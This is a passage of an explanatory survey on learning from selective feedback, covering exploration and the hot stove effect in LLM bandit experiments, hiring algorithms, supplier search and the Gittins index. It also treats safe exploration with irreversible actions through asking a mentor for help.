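Researchers have given language models similar tasks by describing the options in text and reporting each result. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek over 100 trials with two options that were equally likely to pay. At one setting, DeepSeek chose each option half the time on average, much as people do. But the share of choices going to each option varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.45, compared with 0.18 for people. The standard deviation would reach its maximum of 0.5 if every run stuck to one option. An early win was often enough to make a model keep choosing the same option. This did not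 lower the models' expected reward here because the options were equally good.

Avoiding an option after a bad result lowers the total reward when that option is the better one. In *TextBandit* (2025), small open models tended to stick with an option they had first picked at random. Phi-2 chose the best option in 25 percent of rounds, the lowest share, and Qwen3-4B in 89 percent, the highest.

Training can make the problem less visible. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained language models on bandit problems with 300 rounds per run. Training lowered their regret, which is the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. But the trained models were more likely than the untrained one to stop choosing the best option for the rest of a run. Before training, the model chose the best option a moderate number of times in most runs. After training, the models chose it either almost always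 or hardly ever in a given run. An evaluator who looks only at the average reward would see an improvement and miss the runs in which the model stopped choosing the best option.

Some models react strongly to the latest result. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) gave GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash a choice between a sure 0 and a gamble that paid 1 with probability 0.9 and lost 10 otherwise. After a loss, the models mostly avoided the gamble on the next trial and then returned to it. They could see what the unchosen option would have paid, so this does not test the hot stove effect. Without that information, they would have seen no new results from the gamble while avoiding it, and they might have stayed away.

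A system can also fail in the opposite way, by repeating an action that had a bad result. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies six small language models that act by writing calls to software tools. All six became more likely to write a failed call again when the call and its error message were in the transcript. Their most likely next output was an exact copy of the failed call in 19 percent of cases, up from 0 percent before the failure. Most of the effect came from the models' tendency to copy the call's text, and the error message did little to offset it.

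These experiments used small or older models, so they are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

### Employers who see only the people they select

An employer learns how well people perform only by hiring them. An applicant it rejects is usually gone for good, but similar applicants keep arriving, so the employer could still correct a wrong opinion of their group. If it stops hiring from that group, it won't get the data it needs to do so.

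The data a learning system does have can also be too favourable. Esponda and Vespa (2018), in *Endogenous sample selection*, had people vote for either a risky or a safe project in each of 100 rounds. Two computers with some information about the risky project also voted, and the majority decided. Participants only learned whether the risky project was good if it went ahead.

For example, suppose half of the risky projects are good, and each computer is independently right 80 percent of the time. If the participant always votes for the risky project, it goes ahead unless both computers oppose it, and 73 percent of the projects that go ahead are good. But her vote matters only when the computers disagree, and only 50 percent of the projects are good in those cases. Participants saw how the computers had voted in past rounds, so they could have worked this out. Almost none did, and participants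 chose the risky project too often. An employer whose recruiters interview only outstanding theatre graduates could similarly overrate theatre graduates in general.

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied 88,666 applications for consulting, finance and data science jobs at a large American company. Recruiters rejected about 95 percent of applicants based on their résumés, and the company hired about 10 percent of those it interviewed. The researchers compared the recruiters' choices with those of two algorithms. The first, a supervised-learning model, used data from past interviews to estimate each applicant's chance of being hired, and selected those with the highest estimates. The second added an exploration bonus to the same kind of estimate, with a larger bonus for applicants whose characteristics were rare in the past data.

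As a simplified example of such a bonus, suppose a firm has interviewed 1,000 graduates of one university and hired 12 percent of them, and has interviewed 25 graduates of another and hired two, or 8 percent. If the firm goes by the hiring rate alone, it stops interviewing at the second university. With the bonus, it ranks each university by the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval for the hiring rate, which is about 14.0 percent for the first and 18.6 percent for the second, so it interviews more graduates of the second. If it hires six of the next 75, the second university's rate is still 8 percent, but the upper end falls to about 13.3 percent and the firm goes back to the first.

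| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 32% (estimated) |
| Model with exploration bonus | 24.3% | 27% (estimated) |

Black and Hispanic applicants made up about 13 percent of the pool. The bonus raised their share of interviews well above this because their characteristics were rarer in the data, although it was not designed to do so. Without access to race, ethnicity or gender, the algorithm still gave them 14 percent of the interviews. A quota had a worse effect on hiring. When Li and colleagues made the supervised model select each group in proportion to its share of applicants, the estimated hiring rate fell to about 10 percent. They suggest that the quota, which applied to every batch of 100 applicants, forced the model to take people from a group when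 its current applicants were weak and limited how many it could take when they were strong.

The hiring rates for the algorithms are estimates because many of the people they chose never had an interview. Li and colleagues estimated how these people would have done from the results of similar applicants whom recruiters had interviewed. This would overstate the algorithms' success if recruiters could spot weaknesses that the data did not record. But the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the applicants strict recruiters selected did no better than those lenient recruiters selected, so recruiters probably had no such ability. In a separate test, Li and colleagues looked at applicants who got an interview only because their recruiter was lenient. The company hired 8.5 percent of those with high scores from the exploration algorithm and 6.3 percent of those with low scores,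 a difference within the margin of error.

The bonus changed who got an interview but showed no sign of improving hiring. The supervised model, which had no bonus, did slightly better, and neither algorithm showed evidence of learning over the 16-month comparison. The method may have slowed learning, because an algorithm could learn only from people it chose whom recruiters had also interviewed. If it chose 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed only five of them, it got five results.

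Simulations by Li and colleagues show the benefit of exploration. When they steadily raised the quality of Black applicants, the algorithm with the exploration bonus detected the change much sooner than the supervised model, which rarely selected anyone from the group and so had little evidence of the improvement. When they instead lowered the quality of a minority group, the algorithm with the bonus selected far fewer of its members once it had learned of the decline.

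### How long to persist

The surest remedy is to show the learner what results the other options would have given. An investor can look up the price of a share she sold, but an employer cannot observe the work of someone it turned away. When the learner cannot see these results, it can learn more about an option only by choosing it again, and after a bad enough result the information is not worth the expected loss.

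Suppose a Bayesian learner has the prior from Denrell's example and can always take a sure 0 instead of the option, whose pay-offs have a variance of 1. If its first two draws average −0.1, it expects −0.07 per draw. One more draw therefore lowers its expected total by 0.07, but the draw might raise its estimate above 0, and this possibility adds about 0.08 to the expected pay-off of every later period. The draw is worthwhile even if only one later period remains. If the first two draws average −1, the learner expects −0.67 per draw. Four more draws would lower its expected total by 2.67 and add only 0.012 to each later period, so they are worthwhile only if more than about 220 periods remain. A plan that allows the learner to stop early would do somewhat better, but for most purposes the learner should drop the option, even though the option will sometimes be better than the sure 0.

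The same applies when bad outcomes are very harmful. *Predator or provider?* models how wild animals learn whether to avoid people. Animals that give more weight to recent encounters are more likely to avoid people altogether, and once they do, they cannot learn that most people are harmless. Avoidance protects the animals where many people are dangerous, but where few are, they miss whatever they could have gained by staying.

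When feedback is noisy, learners can also protect themselves by updating their estimates more slowly. Suppose a learner values an option at 1 and gets a result of −2. If it moves its estimate halfway towards each new result, the estimate falls to −0.5, and it switches to a safe option worth 0. If it moves only a tenth of the way, the estimate falls to 0.7 and it tries the option again. In simulations of organisations choosing among many options, *Cautious Exploitation* finds that slow updating with very little deliberate exploration works well when results are noisy. Deliberate exploration matters more when one trial reveals an option's value and the difficulty is finding a good option, as in Edison's search for a light-bulb filament.

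Learners who adapt slowly or remember unreliably are less likely to reject a good option after a few bad results. But Denrell and March pointed out in their original paper that these learners also stay longer with bad options.

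## Testing known suppliers while searching for new ones

A learner that gives up on a disappointing option can try another it knows or search for a new one. Searching makes its choice set endogenous, because it can only choose from what its earlier searches have found. For example, a town that needs its roads repaired can hire a supplier it has used before or spend time and money finding others. *Searching for “Arms”* (Fershtman and Pavan, 2025) solves a general version of this problem exactly. In its solution, each known supplier has a score, searching has its own score, and the learner always chooses whichever has the highest.

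### When to stop looking

In a simpler problem, each search costs c and reveals one new supplier, whose value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The buyer can return to any supplier it has found, and will use only one in the end. If the best so far is worth r, the next search finds a better one with probability 1 − r, and the average improvement is then (1 − r)/2. The expected gain from one more search is therefore (1 − r)²/2, and the buyer should continue as long as this exceeds c. The cutoff is the r at which

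c = (1 − r)²/2.

If c = 0.02, the buyer stops once it has a supplier worth at least 0.8. If c = 0.08, it stops at 0.6.

The cutoff also equals the expected value of searching, net of search costs. With a cutoff of 0.8, one search in five succeeds, so the buyer expects to search five times at a total cost of 0.1. The supplier it chooses is worth 0.9 on average, which leaves 0.8. A buyer with no supplier would therefore be indifferent between searching and a guaranteed 0.8.

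Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) extended this rule to options that differ from each other. Weitzman described them as closed boxes that Pandora can open for a fee, and called each box's cutoff its reservation price. Pandora should open the box with the highest reservation price first, and stop when the best prize she has found exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

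This order can be surprising, as in an example adapted from *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025). A buyer has an offer that would save it 10, and can try two other suppliers at a cost of 1 each. A trial of supplier 1 reveals a saving of 14 or 0, with equal probability. A trial of supplier 2 reveals a saving of 18 with probability 1/5, and 0 otherwise. If the buyer has time for only one trial, it should choose supplier 1, which gives an expected net saving of 11, against 10.6 for supplier 2. But if it has time for both, it should start with supplier 2, which gives an expected net saving of 11.4, against 11.3 if it starts with supplier 1.

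The reservation prices give the right order without this comparison of plans. For supplier 1, the price z solves ½(14 − z) = 1, so z is 12. For supplier 2, it solves ⅕(18 − z) = 1, so z is 13. The severity of the bad outcomes doesn't affect the order, because the buyer can fall back on something else. Supplier 2 is worth testing first, despite its lower chance of success, because a success ends the search and saves the cost of testing supplier 1.

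### The Gittins index

Pandora learns everything about a box by opening it once, and she benefits only from the box she finally chooses. A town, by contrast, may need to hire a contractor for several jobs before it can judge them, and it gets some benefit from each job. The town's problem is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a row of slot machines, in which pulling one arm doesn't change the others. The player values a reward in the next period at δ times the same reward now, where δ is below 1.

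Solving such a problem directly is slow, because even ten contractors with five possible records each give almost ten million combinations. In 1974, John Gittins and David Jones showed that the player can instead calculate one number for each arm separately and always pull the arm with the highest number. Many people had thought the problem could not be solved. Scully and Terenin repeat a story about an eminent mathematician who still said so after a colleague told him of the solution.

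An arm's Gittins index is the guaranteed payment per period that would make the player indifferent between taking that payment forever and pulling the arm at least once, with the option to switch to the payment later. It also equals the highest ratio of expected discounted pay-off to expected discounted time that the player can get from the arm by choosing when to stop pulling it.

For example, suppose half of all contractors are good. A good one does a satisfactory job half the time, and a bad one never does. Leaving prices aside for now, a satisfactory job is worth 1, an unsatisfactory one is worth nothing, and δ is 0.9. One satisfactory job proves that the contractor is good, so the town can expect an average value of 0.5 from each of that contractor's later jobs.

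The best ratio for a new contractor comes from dropping it if the first job fails and keeping it forever otherwise. The first job succeeds with probability 0.25. A success is worth 1 now and 4.5 in later jobs, so the expected pay-off is 0.25 × 5.5 = 1.375. The expected discounted time is 1 for the first job plus 0.25 × 9 for the later ones, or 3.25. The index is therefore 1.375/3.25, or about 0.42, well above the 0.25 that the town expects from the first job. Each failure lowers it:

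| Failures so far, with no success | Probability that the contractor is good | Gittins index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.42 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.37 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.29 |
| 3 | 11% | 0.20 |
| 4 | 6% | 0.13 |

Like the Bayesian learners in the previous section, a town that follows the index can still drop a good contractor after a run of bad luck. The index only ensures that no other policy does better on average.

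### An index for searching

In each period of Fershtman and Pavan's model, the buyer either uses one supplier from its consideration set or searches for new ones. A search takes up the period, may cost money, and adds a random batch of suppliers to the set. The buyer cannot choose which suppliers a search will find. When a new supplier arrives, the buyer sees its category, which determines what the buyer expects from it before any trial.

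The cost and results of a search can depend on earlier searches, so a buyer whose last three searches found nobody may conclude that few suppliers are left. But search results cannot depend on how well any known supplier has performed.

Operations researchers had already shown that indexes can be used when the set of options grows. Whittle (1981), in *Arm-Acquiring Bandits*, proved that the Gittins rule stays optimal when new projects keep appearing. *Branching bandit processes* (1988) covers arms that produce new arms when pulled. Searching can be treated as one of these arms, with a negative pay-off and new suppliers as the arms it produces. Fershtman and Pavan add a way to calculate the index for searching, and use it to work out how the buyer will behave.

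The search index is the highest ratio of expected discounted pay-off to expected discounted time that the buyer can get by searching and then using only suppliers found in this search or later ones. The calculation is recursive because the buyer will later choose between these new suppliers and another search, and that choice depends on the later search indexes. Fershtman and Pavan prove that the best time to stop counting pay-offs and time is when the search index and the indexes of all the new suppliers are at or below the search index's starting value.

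Suppose each search by the town takes one period, costs nothing, and finds exactly one new contractor of the kind described above. If the town tries each newcomer once before searching again, the ratio of expected pay-off to expected discounted time is 0.315. If it allows two tries, the expected pay-off is 1.79 and the expected discounted time is 5.44, so the ratio is 0.33. With three tries, the ratio falls to 0.324. The search index is the highest of these ratios, 0.33. This agrees with the table, where a contractor with one failure has an index of 0.37 and gets another job, while one with two failures has 0.29 and does not. If each search also cost 0.5, the search index would fall to about 0.24 and the town would allow a third try.

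This calculation does not depend on what the town knows about its current contractors, because they do not affect whom a search will find and do not change while the town searches. They matter only when the town compares its best contractor's index with 0.33. A town whose best contractor has an index of 0.29 should search, whether it has one contractor or twenty.

Better search results do not always make searching more attractive. Suppose every search also turned up a contractor worth a guaranteed 0.3 per period. The town would value this contractor if searches stopped finding anyone else. But 0.3 is below 0.33, so the contractor does not enter the ratio, and the town searches in exactly the same cases as before.

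### Replacing old suppliers or returning to them

If searching is always equally productive, the town never needs to return to a contractor it has dropped. The contractor's index stays at 0.29 while the contractor is unused, and searching again always has an index of 0.33. The same is true if searching gets more productive. The consideration set keeps growing, but the town uses only its latest finds, so in effect each search replaces the old set with a new one.

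If searching gets less productive, the town may go back to a contractor it had dropped. Suppose there is only one more contractor to find. The town still searches after its current contractor's second failure, because Fershtman and Pavan prove that when searching is stable or deteriorating, the buyer should decide on each search as if it were the last. If the newcomer also fails twice, both contractors have an index of 0.29. With nobody else to find, the town gives one of them a third job and turns to the other if that fails. So if a buyer that follows the index rule goes back to a supplier it had dropped for a search, an observer can infer that its search prospects have worsened.

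### Too much loyalty and too much searching

Fershtman and Pavan apply the model to a buyer that does not know how many firms are in the market. Each search finds each remaining firm with a fixed probability. Suppose that probability is one half and the buyer's initial beliefs about the number of firms follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 8. The buyer then expects 4 undiscovered firms after one search and 2 after two, regardless of how many it has found. Its search index falls with each search, so it tolerates more failures from the firms it knows.

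If the buyer's beliefs are more concentrated than a Poisson distribution, each firm it finds is evidence that fewer are left, which makes the buyer even more tolerant. If its beliefs are more spread out, finding more firms in a given number of searches is evidence that the market is larger, which makes the buyer less tolerant.

A firm can also benefit from being found late. Suppose two firms have the same costs and face the same rivals with the same records, but the buyer found one after two searches and the other after five. The firm found after five searches can expect more work and higher profits, because the buyer is less likely to find further competitors.

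The model also predicts inefficiency when firms know their own costs and the buyer does not. The buyer asks for bids and must leave efficient firms some profit so that they do not overstate their costs. A buyer that cares only about its own surplus therefore treats a cost of c as c + G(c)/g(c), where G(c) is the share of firms with costs of at most c and g is its density. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, this doubles every cost, so the buyer treats a cost of 0.12 as 0.24.

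In the contractor example, a firm's index falls by whatever cost the buyer assigns to it. Suppose each search has a 50 percent chance of finding one firm. The search index is then 0.21 for a buyer that counts the firms' profits as a benefit, and 0.17 for a buyer that counts only its own surplus. The numbers of failures they allow before searching again are:

| Firm's cost | Buyer counts everyone's surplus | Buyer counts only its own |
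|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 1 |

The second buyer keeps the cheap firm too long and gives up on the expensive one too soon. The cheapest firm has no mark-up on its cost, while the search index falls by an average of the mark-ups on the firms the buyer expects to use. Searching therefore becomes less attractive relative to the cheap firm and more attractive relative to the expensive one. Fershtman and Pavan prove that the buyer is too patient with firms whose cost is below a certain cutoff (entrenchment) and searches for new firms too soon when a firm's cost is above it (excessive solicitation). They do not test these predictions on procurement data.

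In a 2024 version of the paper, Fershtman and Pavan also study recruitment and find that lowering the standard for minority candidates can reduce the number hired. The lower standard makes searching for new candidates more valuable, so a recruiter may search instead of giving a second interview to a minority candidate who did poorly in the first. This cannot happen if one interview reveals everything about a candidate.

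### When one option affects another

An index works because each option can be assessed on its own, so it fails when testing one supplier provides information about another. Suppose the buyer with a saving of 10 in hand and two suppliers to try can also try a third, which could never save it anything. A trial of the third supplier costs 1 and reveals how trials of the other two would turn out, but the buyer must still pay for a trial of whichever it picks. Starting with the third supplier is worth 11.6, compared with 11.4 for the best plan without it. Without the other two suppliers, the same trial would waste money, so no index calculated from the third supplier alone can be right in both cases.

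Real buyers often judge one supplier by their experience with another. A town that has a bad experience with one local contractor may lower its opinion of the rest, much as the hiring algorithms in the previous section used each interview to assess similar applicants. *Branching bandits* (Keller and Oldale, 2003) shows that a reservation-price rule is still optimal under one kind of dependence, where pay-offs are correlated because projects branch from a common earlier stage.

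An index can also fail if testing one supplier closes off another option. Without the third supplier, trying supplier 2 might make the existing offer lapse. If that offer saves 10, starting with supplier 1 is worth 11 and starting with supplier 2 is worth 7.4, so the buyer should start with supplier 1. If the offer saves only 1, starting with supplier 1 is worth 7.3, while starting with supplier 2 is still worth 7.4. An index would have to rank supplier 1 higher in the first case and supplier 2 higher in the second, although neither supplier has changed.

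Fershtman and Pavan's consideration set never shrinks, but real suppliers may find other customers when a buyer looks elsewhere. If searching is stable or improving, and suppliers leave only when the buyer searches, this makes no difference, because the buyer would not have returned to them. It matters when searching deteriorates, as in the case with one contractor left to find, where the town searched after its current contractor's second failure. If searching means losing that contractor for good, searching then is worth 2.25 in total, but giving the contractor a third job first is worth 2.37, so comparing 0.29 with 0.33 leads the town to search too early.

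Suppliers might also get better or worse while nobody is using them. Problems with arms that change when idle are called restless bandits, and *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information* (2015) notes that they generally have no optimal index rule, although some have good approximate ones. Olszewski and Weber (2015), in *A more general Pandora's rule?*, cite a proof that the Gittins index cannot be extended to bandits with switching costs.

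In an example from Fershtman and Pavan, choosing one way to use an arm rules out another. Arm 1 pays 1,000 the first time and then either 1 or 10 per period, with equal odds. Arm 2 can pay 100 once or 11 in every period, and the player must choose permanently between these when first pulling it. With δ = 0.9, the player should start with arm 1. If it turns out to pay 10, the player should take the single 100 and return to arm 1, for a discounted total of 190, against 110 from taking 11 forever. If arm 1 pays only 1, taking 11 forever is better, at 110 against 109. The right way to use arm 2 therefore depends on arm 1, even though the two are statistically independent. Searching also leaves the buyer with later decisions about how to use what it finds, so it was not obvious that search would have an index.

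Giving the searcher another option can have the same effect. In *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, Doval (2017) lets the searcher take a box without opening it. In one of her examples, a student has places at two schools, and each visit reduces his payoff by 0.25. School A is worth 1, 2 or 5, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and school B is worth 0 or 3 with equal odds. By Weitzman's rule, he should visit A first. But if he can enrol at A without seeing it, he should visit B first, because he can then skip the visit to A if B is worth 0. His expected payoff is 2.625 if he starts with B and 2.5625 if he starts with A. Doval proves that no index rule is optimal for this problem in general.

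An index may still be a good approximation in such cases. Scully and Terenin report that index rules perform well in several problems where they are not optimal, including finding the best settings for a system that is expensive to test.

### Other models of consideration sets

According to *Bounded Rationality I* (Dean, 2022), marketing researchers have used consideration sets since the 1960s because they doubted that shoppers think hard about every available product. Much of the later work is about what an observer can learn from people's choices without seeing their consideration sets.

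Masatlioglu and Nakajima (2013), in *Choice by iterative search*, model how the set of options grows during a search. In one version, a shopper on a website looks at a camera, sees the alternatives listed on its page, moves to the one she likes best, and continues until no listed camera is better than the current one. Suppose she likes camera X best, then Y, then Z. Z's page lists only Y, and Y's page lists X. Starting from Z, she ends up with X. If Y is sold out, she stays with Z, even though X is still in stock. Removing a camera she wouldn't have bought changes what she buys, although her preferences stay the same.

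If a buyer starts at Z and buys X, an observer who knows where she started can conclude that she prefers X to Z. If she buys Z instead, the observer learns nothing about her preferences, since she may never have seen anything else.

Unlike Fershtman and Pavan's buyer, this shopper follows a fixed procedure and does not weigh the cost of looking further against the likely benefit. The camera she likes best so far also affects what she finds next. In Fershtman and Pavan's model, the buyer's experience with known suppliers can affect whether it searches but not what the search finds, and their proof relies on this condition.

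*An Empirical Model of Consideration through Search* (Wildenbeest, 2024) presents a method for estimating consideration sets from data. Its consumers search non-sequentially, deciding which products to investigate before seeing any results. A bad result therefore cannot prompt them to look for more products, whereas a series of failures sends Fershtman and Pavan's buyer back to searching.

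## Learning where some mistakes cannot be undone

The buyer in the previous section could go back to any supplier it had found, so a bad choice affected only one period. Other choices affect every later period too. An action is irreversible if the agent can never return to some earlier states or options after taking it, as when a robot drives off a quay.

*Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and the other leads to a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. The agent cannot find out which is which before it acts.

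Suppose the agent has 1,001 steps, gets no reward on the first, and picks the first of its two actions with probability q. If that action leads to Heaven, the agent loses an average of 1,000(1 − q) compared with the best choice. If it leads to Hell, the average loss is 1,000q. Whatever q is, the larger of these losses is at least 500, and it grows in proportion to the number of steps. With two slot machines that paid 1 and 0, the agent would lose at most 1, because it could switch after the first pull.

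Here, an agent's past actions change its options. An agent in Hell usually has the same actions as before, but they all keep it in Hell, so it has lost the option of reaching Heaven.

### When recovery is possible

An MDP is communicating if the agent can get from any state to any other, even if this takes many steps. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes a multichain MDP as one whose states fall into components, such as Heaven and Hell, some of which the agent cannot reach from others.

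Some irreversible steps do not matter. Nobody can remove cream from coffee, but most people who add it are happy with the result. *On Reward Structures* therefore calls an MDP irrecoverable only if the best achievable long-run average reward differs between components.

A weakly communicating MDP is an intermediate case. It has one set of states among which the agent can always move, plus others that it eventually leaves for good under any policy. The best long-run average reward is then the same from every starting state, and *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) uses this condition to guarantee that an agent can learn the optimal policy. But learning can still be slow. Many algorithms optimistically treat anything untried as good, so they may keep looking for a state they can't reach. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018)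 gives an algorithm that avoids this problem. It also proves that no algorithm can achieve logarithmic regret without first going through a period of linear regret whose length is exponential in the MDP's parameters.

### Two definitions of regret

Whether an agent in Hell has failed depends on how the evaluator measures regret. One definition compares the agent with a reference policy in the states the agent visits. In Hell, the reference policy would also earn 0, so the agent's regret stops growing. The other definition lets the reference policy follow its own path from the same starting state. The reference policy then goes to Heaven, and the agent's regret over 100 steps is 99.

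The first definition is common. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a version that divides time into episodes and compares the agent with the best policy from wherever the agent is when each episode starts. If the 100 steps form ten episodes of ten, an agent that goes to Hell on its first step has a regret of 9 in the first episode and 0 in the other nine. Its average regret per step shrinks towards zero as the episodes continue, which is the usual criterion for successful learning.

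Kosoy points out that algorithms that do well by this measure in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. For example, suppose an agent picks an action at random on 1 percent of its steps, and one of its two actions leads to a trap. Even if it never chooses that action deliberately, it has a 0.5 percent chance of entering the trap at each step, and a 99.3 percent chance of entering it within 1,000 steps.

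The first definition is reasonable when the agent has little influence on which states it visits. A spam filter, for example, mostly has to handle whatever email arrives. For a surgical robot, the first definition would leave out most of the harm from a fatal error.

### Three ways out

Theorists have gotten around the Heaven or Hell problem by adding one of three assumptions. Most assume the agent can recover, either because the MDP is communicating or because someone resets the agent to the start after each episode. With resets, an agent that goes to Hell in the first episode can choose Heaven in all the rest. More complicated problems may need more resets, and *On Reward Structures* conjectures that the unavoidable regret grows at least in proportion to the number of separate components.

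Other researchers assume that the agent has prior knowledge. Some give it a list of the actions that cause a catastrophe, while others give it one policy known to be safe and also reset it periodically. Kosoy argues that this is a modest assumption, since people already have such knowledge for any task a person can do. Writing it down is difficult because much of it is intuitive.

That leaves asking for help, where a person shows the agent what to do in situations it does not understand. (A later section covers penalties for closing off options, which also aim to prevent irreversible mistakes.)

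### Learning from a mentor

In Plaut and colleagues' model, the agent can ask a mentor at any step, and the mentor shows what they would do in the agent's current state. The agent never observes its rewards and learns only from these answers. Its regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when both start from the same state and each follows its own path. The agent should end up with little regret per step and rarely need to ask.

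In Heaven or Hell, the agent needs to ask only one question. In larger problems, it has to decide when an earlier answer still applies, and Plaut and colleagues handle this by assuming local generalisation. They represent each state as a point in n-dimensional space. They assume that if the agent is in state s and copies what the mentor would do in a different state s′, the chance of catastrophe differs from the chance under the mentor's own choice in s by at most L times the distance between s and s′, where L is a constant.

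For example, an automated lorry delivers to villages across frozen lakes. On each trip it measures the thickness of the ice, then crosses or drives round. The mentor is an experienced driver who crosses when the ice is thicker than a threshold the lorry does not know. If L is 0.0001 per centimetre, copying a decision the mentor made on ice 1 cm thicker or thinner adds at most 0.01 percentage points to the risk of an accident.

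The agent keeps a list of rules that the mentor might be following, with a weight for each. On each of T trips, it does the following:

1. It measures the ice and draws a proposed action, giving each action a probability equal to the total weight of the rules that recommend it.
2. Among the unfamiliar cases where it previously asked for help, it finds the closest one in which the mentor chose the proposed action.
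3. If that case is more than a distance ε away, it asks the mentor, does what the mentor does, and stores the answer. Otherwise it carries out its own proposal.
4. On a random fraction k/T of trips, it asks the mentor even if the case is familiar, and multiplies the weight of every rule that gave the wrong answer by about 0.37.

Suppose ε is 1 cm, and the mentor has crossed on 30 cm of ice and driven round at 20 cm. If the agent proposes to cross on 30.5 cm of ice, it crosses without asking. At 25 cm it asks the mentor, because no earlier answer is within 1 cm. It would also ask before crossing at 20.2 cm, because the mentor's answer at 20 cm supports only driving round.

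Plaut and colleagues prove that this works in three steps, called reductions because each turns one problem into an easier one. The first starts from a learner that receives the right answer after every trip. Suppose the mentor's threshold is one of eight values. A learner that follows the majority of the remaining thresholds makes at most three mistakes, since each mistake eliminates at least half of them. If it receives the answer on only a random tenth of trips, the limit rises tenfold, to an average of 30 mistakes.

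The second reduction adds the check for unfamiliar cases. The agent can still disagree with the mentor, but only when the mentor has taken the same action in a case within 1 cm of the current one. Each mistake then adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, so 30 mistakes add at most 0.003 over all the trips.

The third reduction converts this limit on risk into a limit on lost reward, without changing the algorithm. The agent never sees any pay-offs, so its behaviour doesn't depend on which outcomes count as catastrophes. The guarantee therefore holds for every definition of a catastrophe at once, including "ending up in a state with poor prospects", provided that the definition satisfies local generalisation. Because the guarantee is this broad, the agent's path stays statistically close to the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues prove that if transitions and rewards also satisfy local generalisation,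 the lost reward is at most T + 1 times the limit on added risk. For 10,000 trips with a maximum reward of 1 each, the lost reward is at most about 30, or 0.3 percent of the maximum.

### The cost of more dimensions

In general, Plaut and colleagues set k to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε to T^(−1/(n+1)). Their bounds are then

regret: O(L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d log T + 1/σ))

queries: O(T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ + D^n)).

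The O means "at most a constant times". Here d measures how complicated the mentor's policy can be, and D is the largest distance between two states that the agent visits (the exact bound uses the average of D^n). σ measures how unpredictable the next state is. It is low if probability can concentrate on a few states, which might be the ones where the agent is wrong. For some simple classes of policy, the bounds hold without any condition on σ and have no 1/σ terms.

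Since the exponent is below 1, regret and queries both grow more slowly than time. As T increases, the average regret per step and the share of steps with a query both approach zero. Plaut and colleagues believe that this is the first such guarantee for general MDPs. But the exponent approaches 1 as the number of dimensions rises. The table shows what the power of T alone implies, leaving out the constants and the other factors:

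| Dimensions (n) | Exponent | Share of steps with a query after a million steps | Steps needed to reach 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3% | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 10% | 10⁶ |
| 10 | 21/22 | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | 201/202 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

The cause is the number of examples needed to cover the space. If the agent needs an answer for every interval of length 0.1 along each dimension, it needs 10 answers for a line of length 1, 100 for a square, and 10 billion for a ten-dimensional cube. The bounds describe the worst case, and an agent that spends most of its time in a small part of the space would ask far fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of recorded examples at the start, so it doesn't have to cover the whole space with questions.

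### Testing the assumptions

A mentor alone is not enough to prevent catastrophe. In the earlier paper *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into many sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent can't use the mentor's answer in one section to work out the correct action in another.

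Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps, 1,000 queries, and L = 1. The agent never makes a query in at least 90 percent of the sections, and in those it is wrong about half the time. Each wrong action carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000, but about 450,000 of them reduce the chance of avoiding one to roughly 1 in 77,000. The guarantee therefore requires a known, limited class of policies that includes the mentor's.

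The agent's regret is measured against the mentor's policy, so an agent that follows its mentor into Hell has no regret. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no almost always safe mentor exists for a high-stakes application, it may be better not to build the application. A mentor can also be too cautious. If a driver has stopped crossing lakes after one frightening trip, an example of the hot stove effect, the agent will learn to avoid them too, without ever observing what a crossing is worth. The mentor must also answer before the agent has to act, which is practical when a lorry is parked but not when it is already skidding.

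Local generalisation is harder to satisfy than it may seem. If two actions are certain to lead to different places, the condition on transitions requires the mentor to act the same way in any two states less than 1/L apart. A driver on a winding mountain road may steer left at one point and right a metre later, so L must be at least 1 per metre.

Plaut and colleagues reply that a good encoding would place such situations far apart. They give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, the two cases would not really be similar, and the encoding should separate them. The agent doesn't need to know the encoding, only how far its current state is from earlier ones.

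But a better encoding can increase the D^n term in the query bound. Stretching all distances by a factor of 10 divides L by 10 but multiplies D^n by 10^n, which is 10 billion in ten dimensions. The agent also needs to measure distances perfectly, which amounts to detecting unfamiliar situations perfectly. Plaut and colleagues call this a major open problem and say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

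### Help with a finite number of states

Kosoy's earlier method works for a finite number of states, actions and hypotheses about the environment. The agent can delegate a step to an advisor, who must never enter a trap and must have at least a small probability of taking the best action. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and the advisor's behaviour in it.

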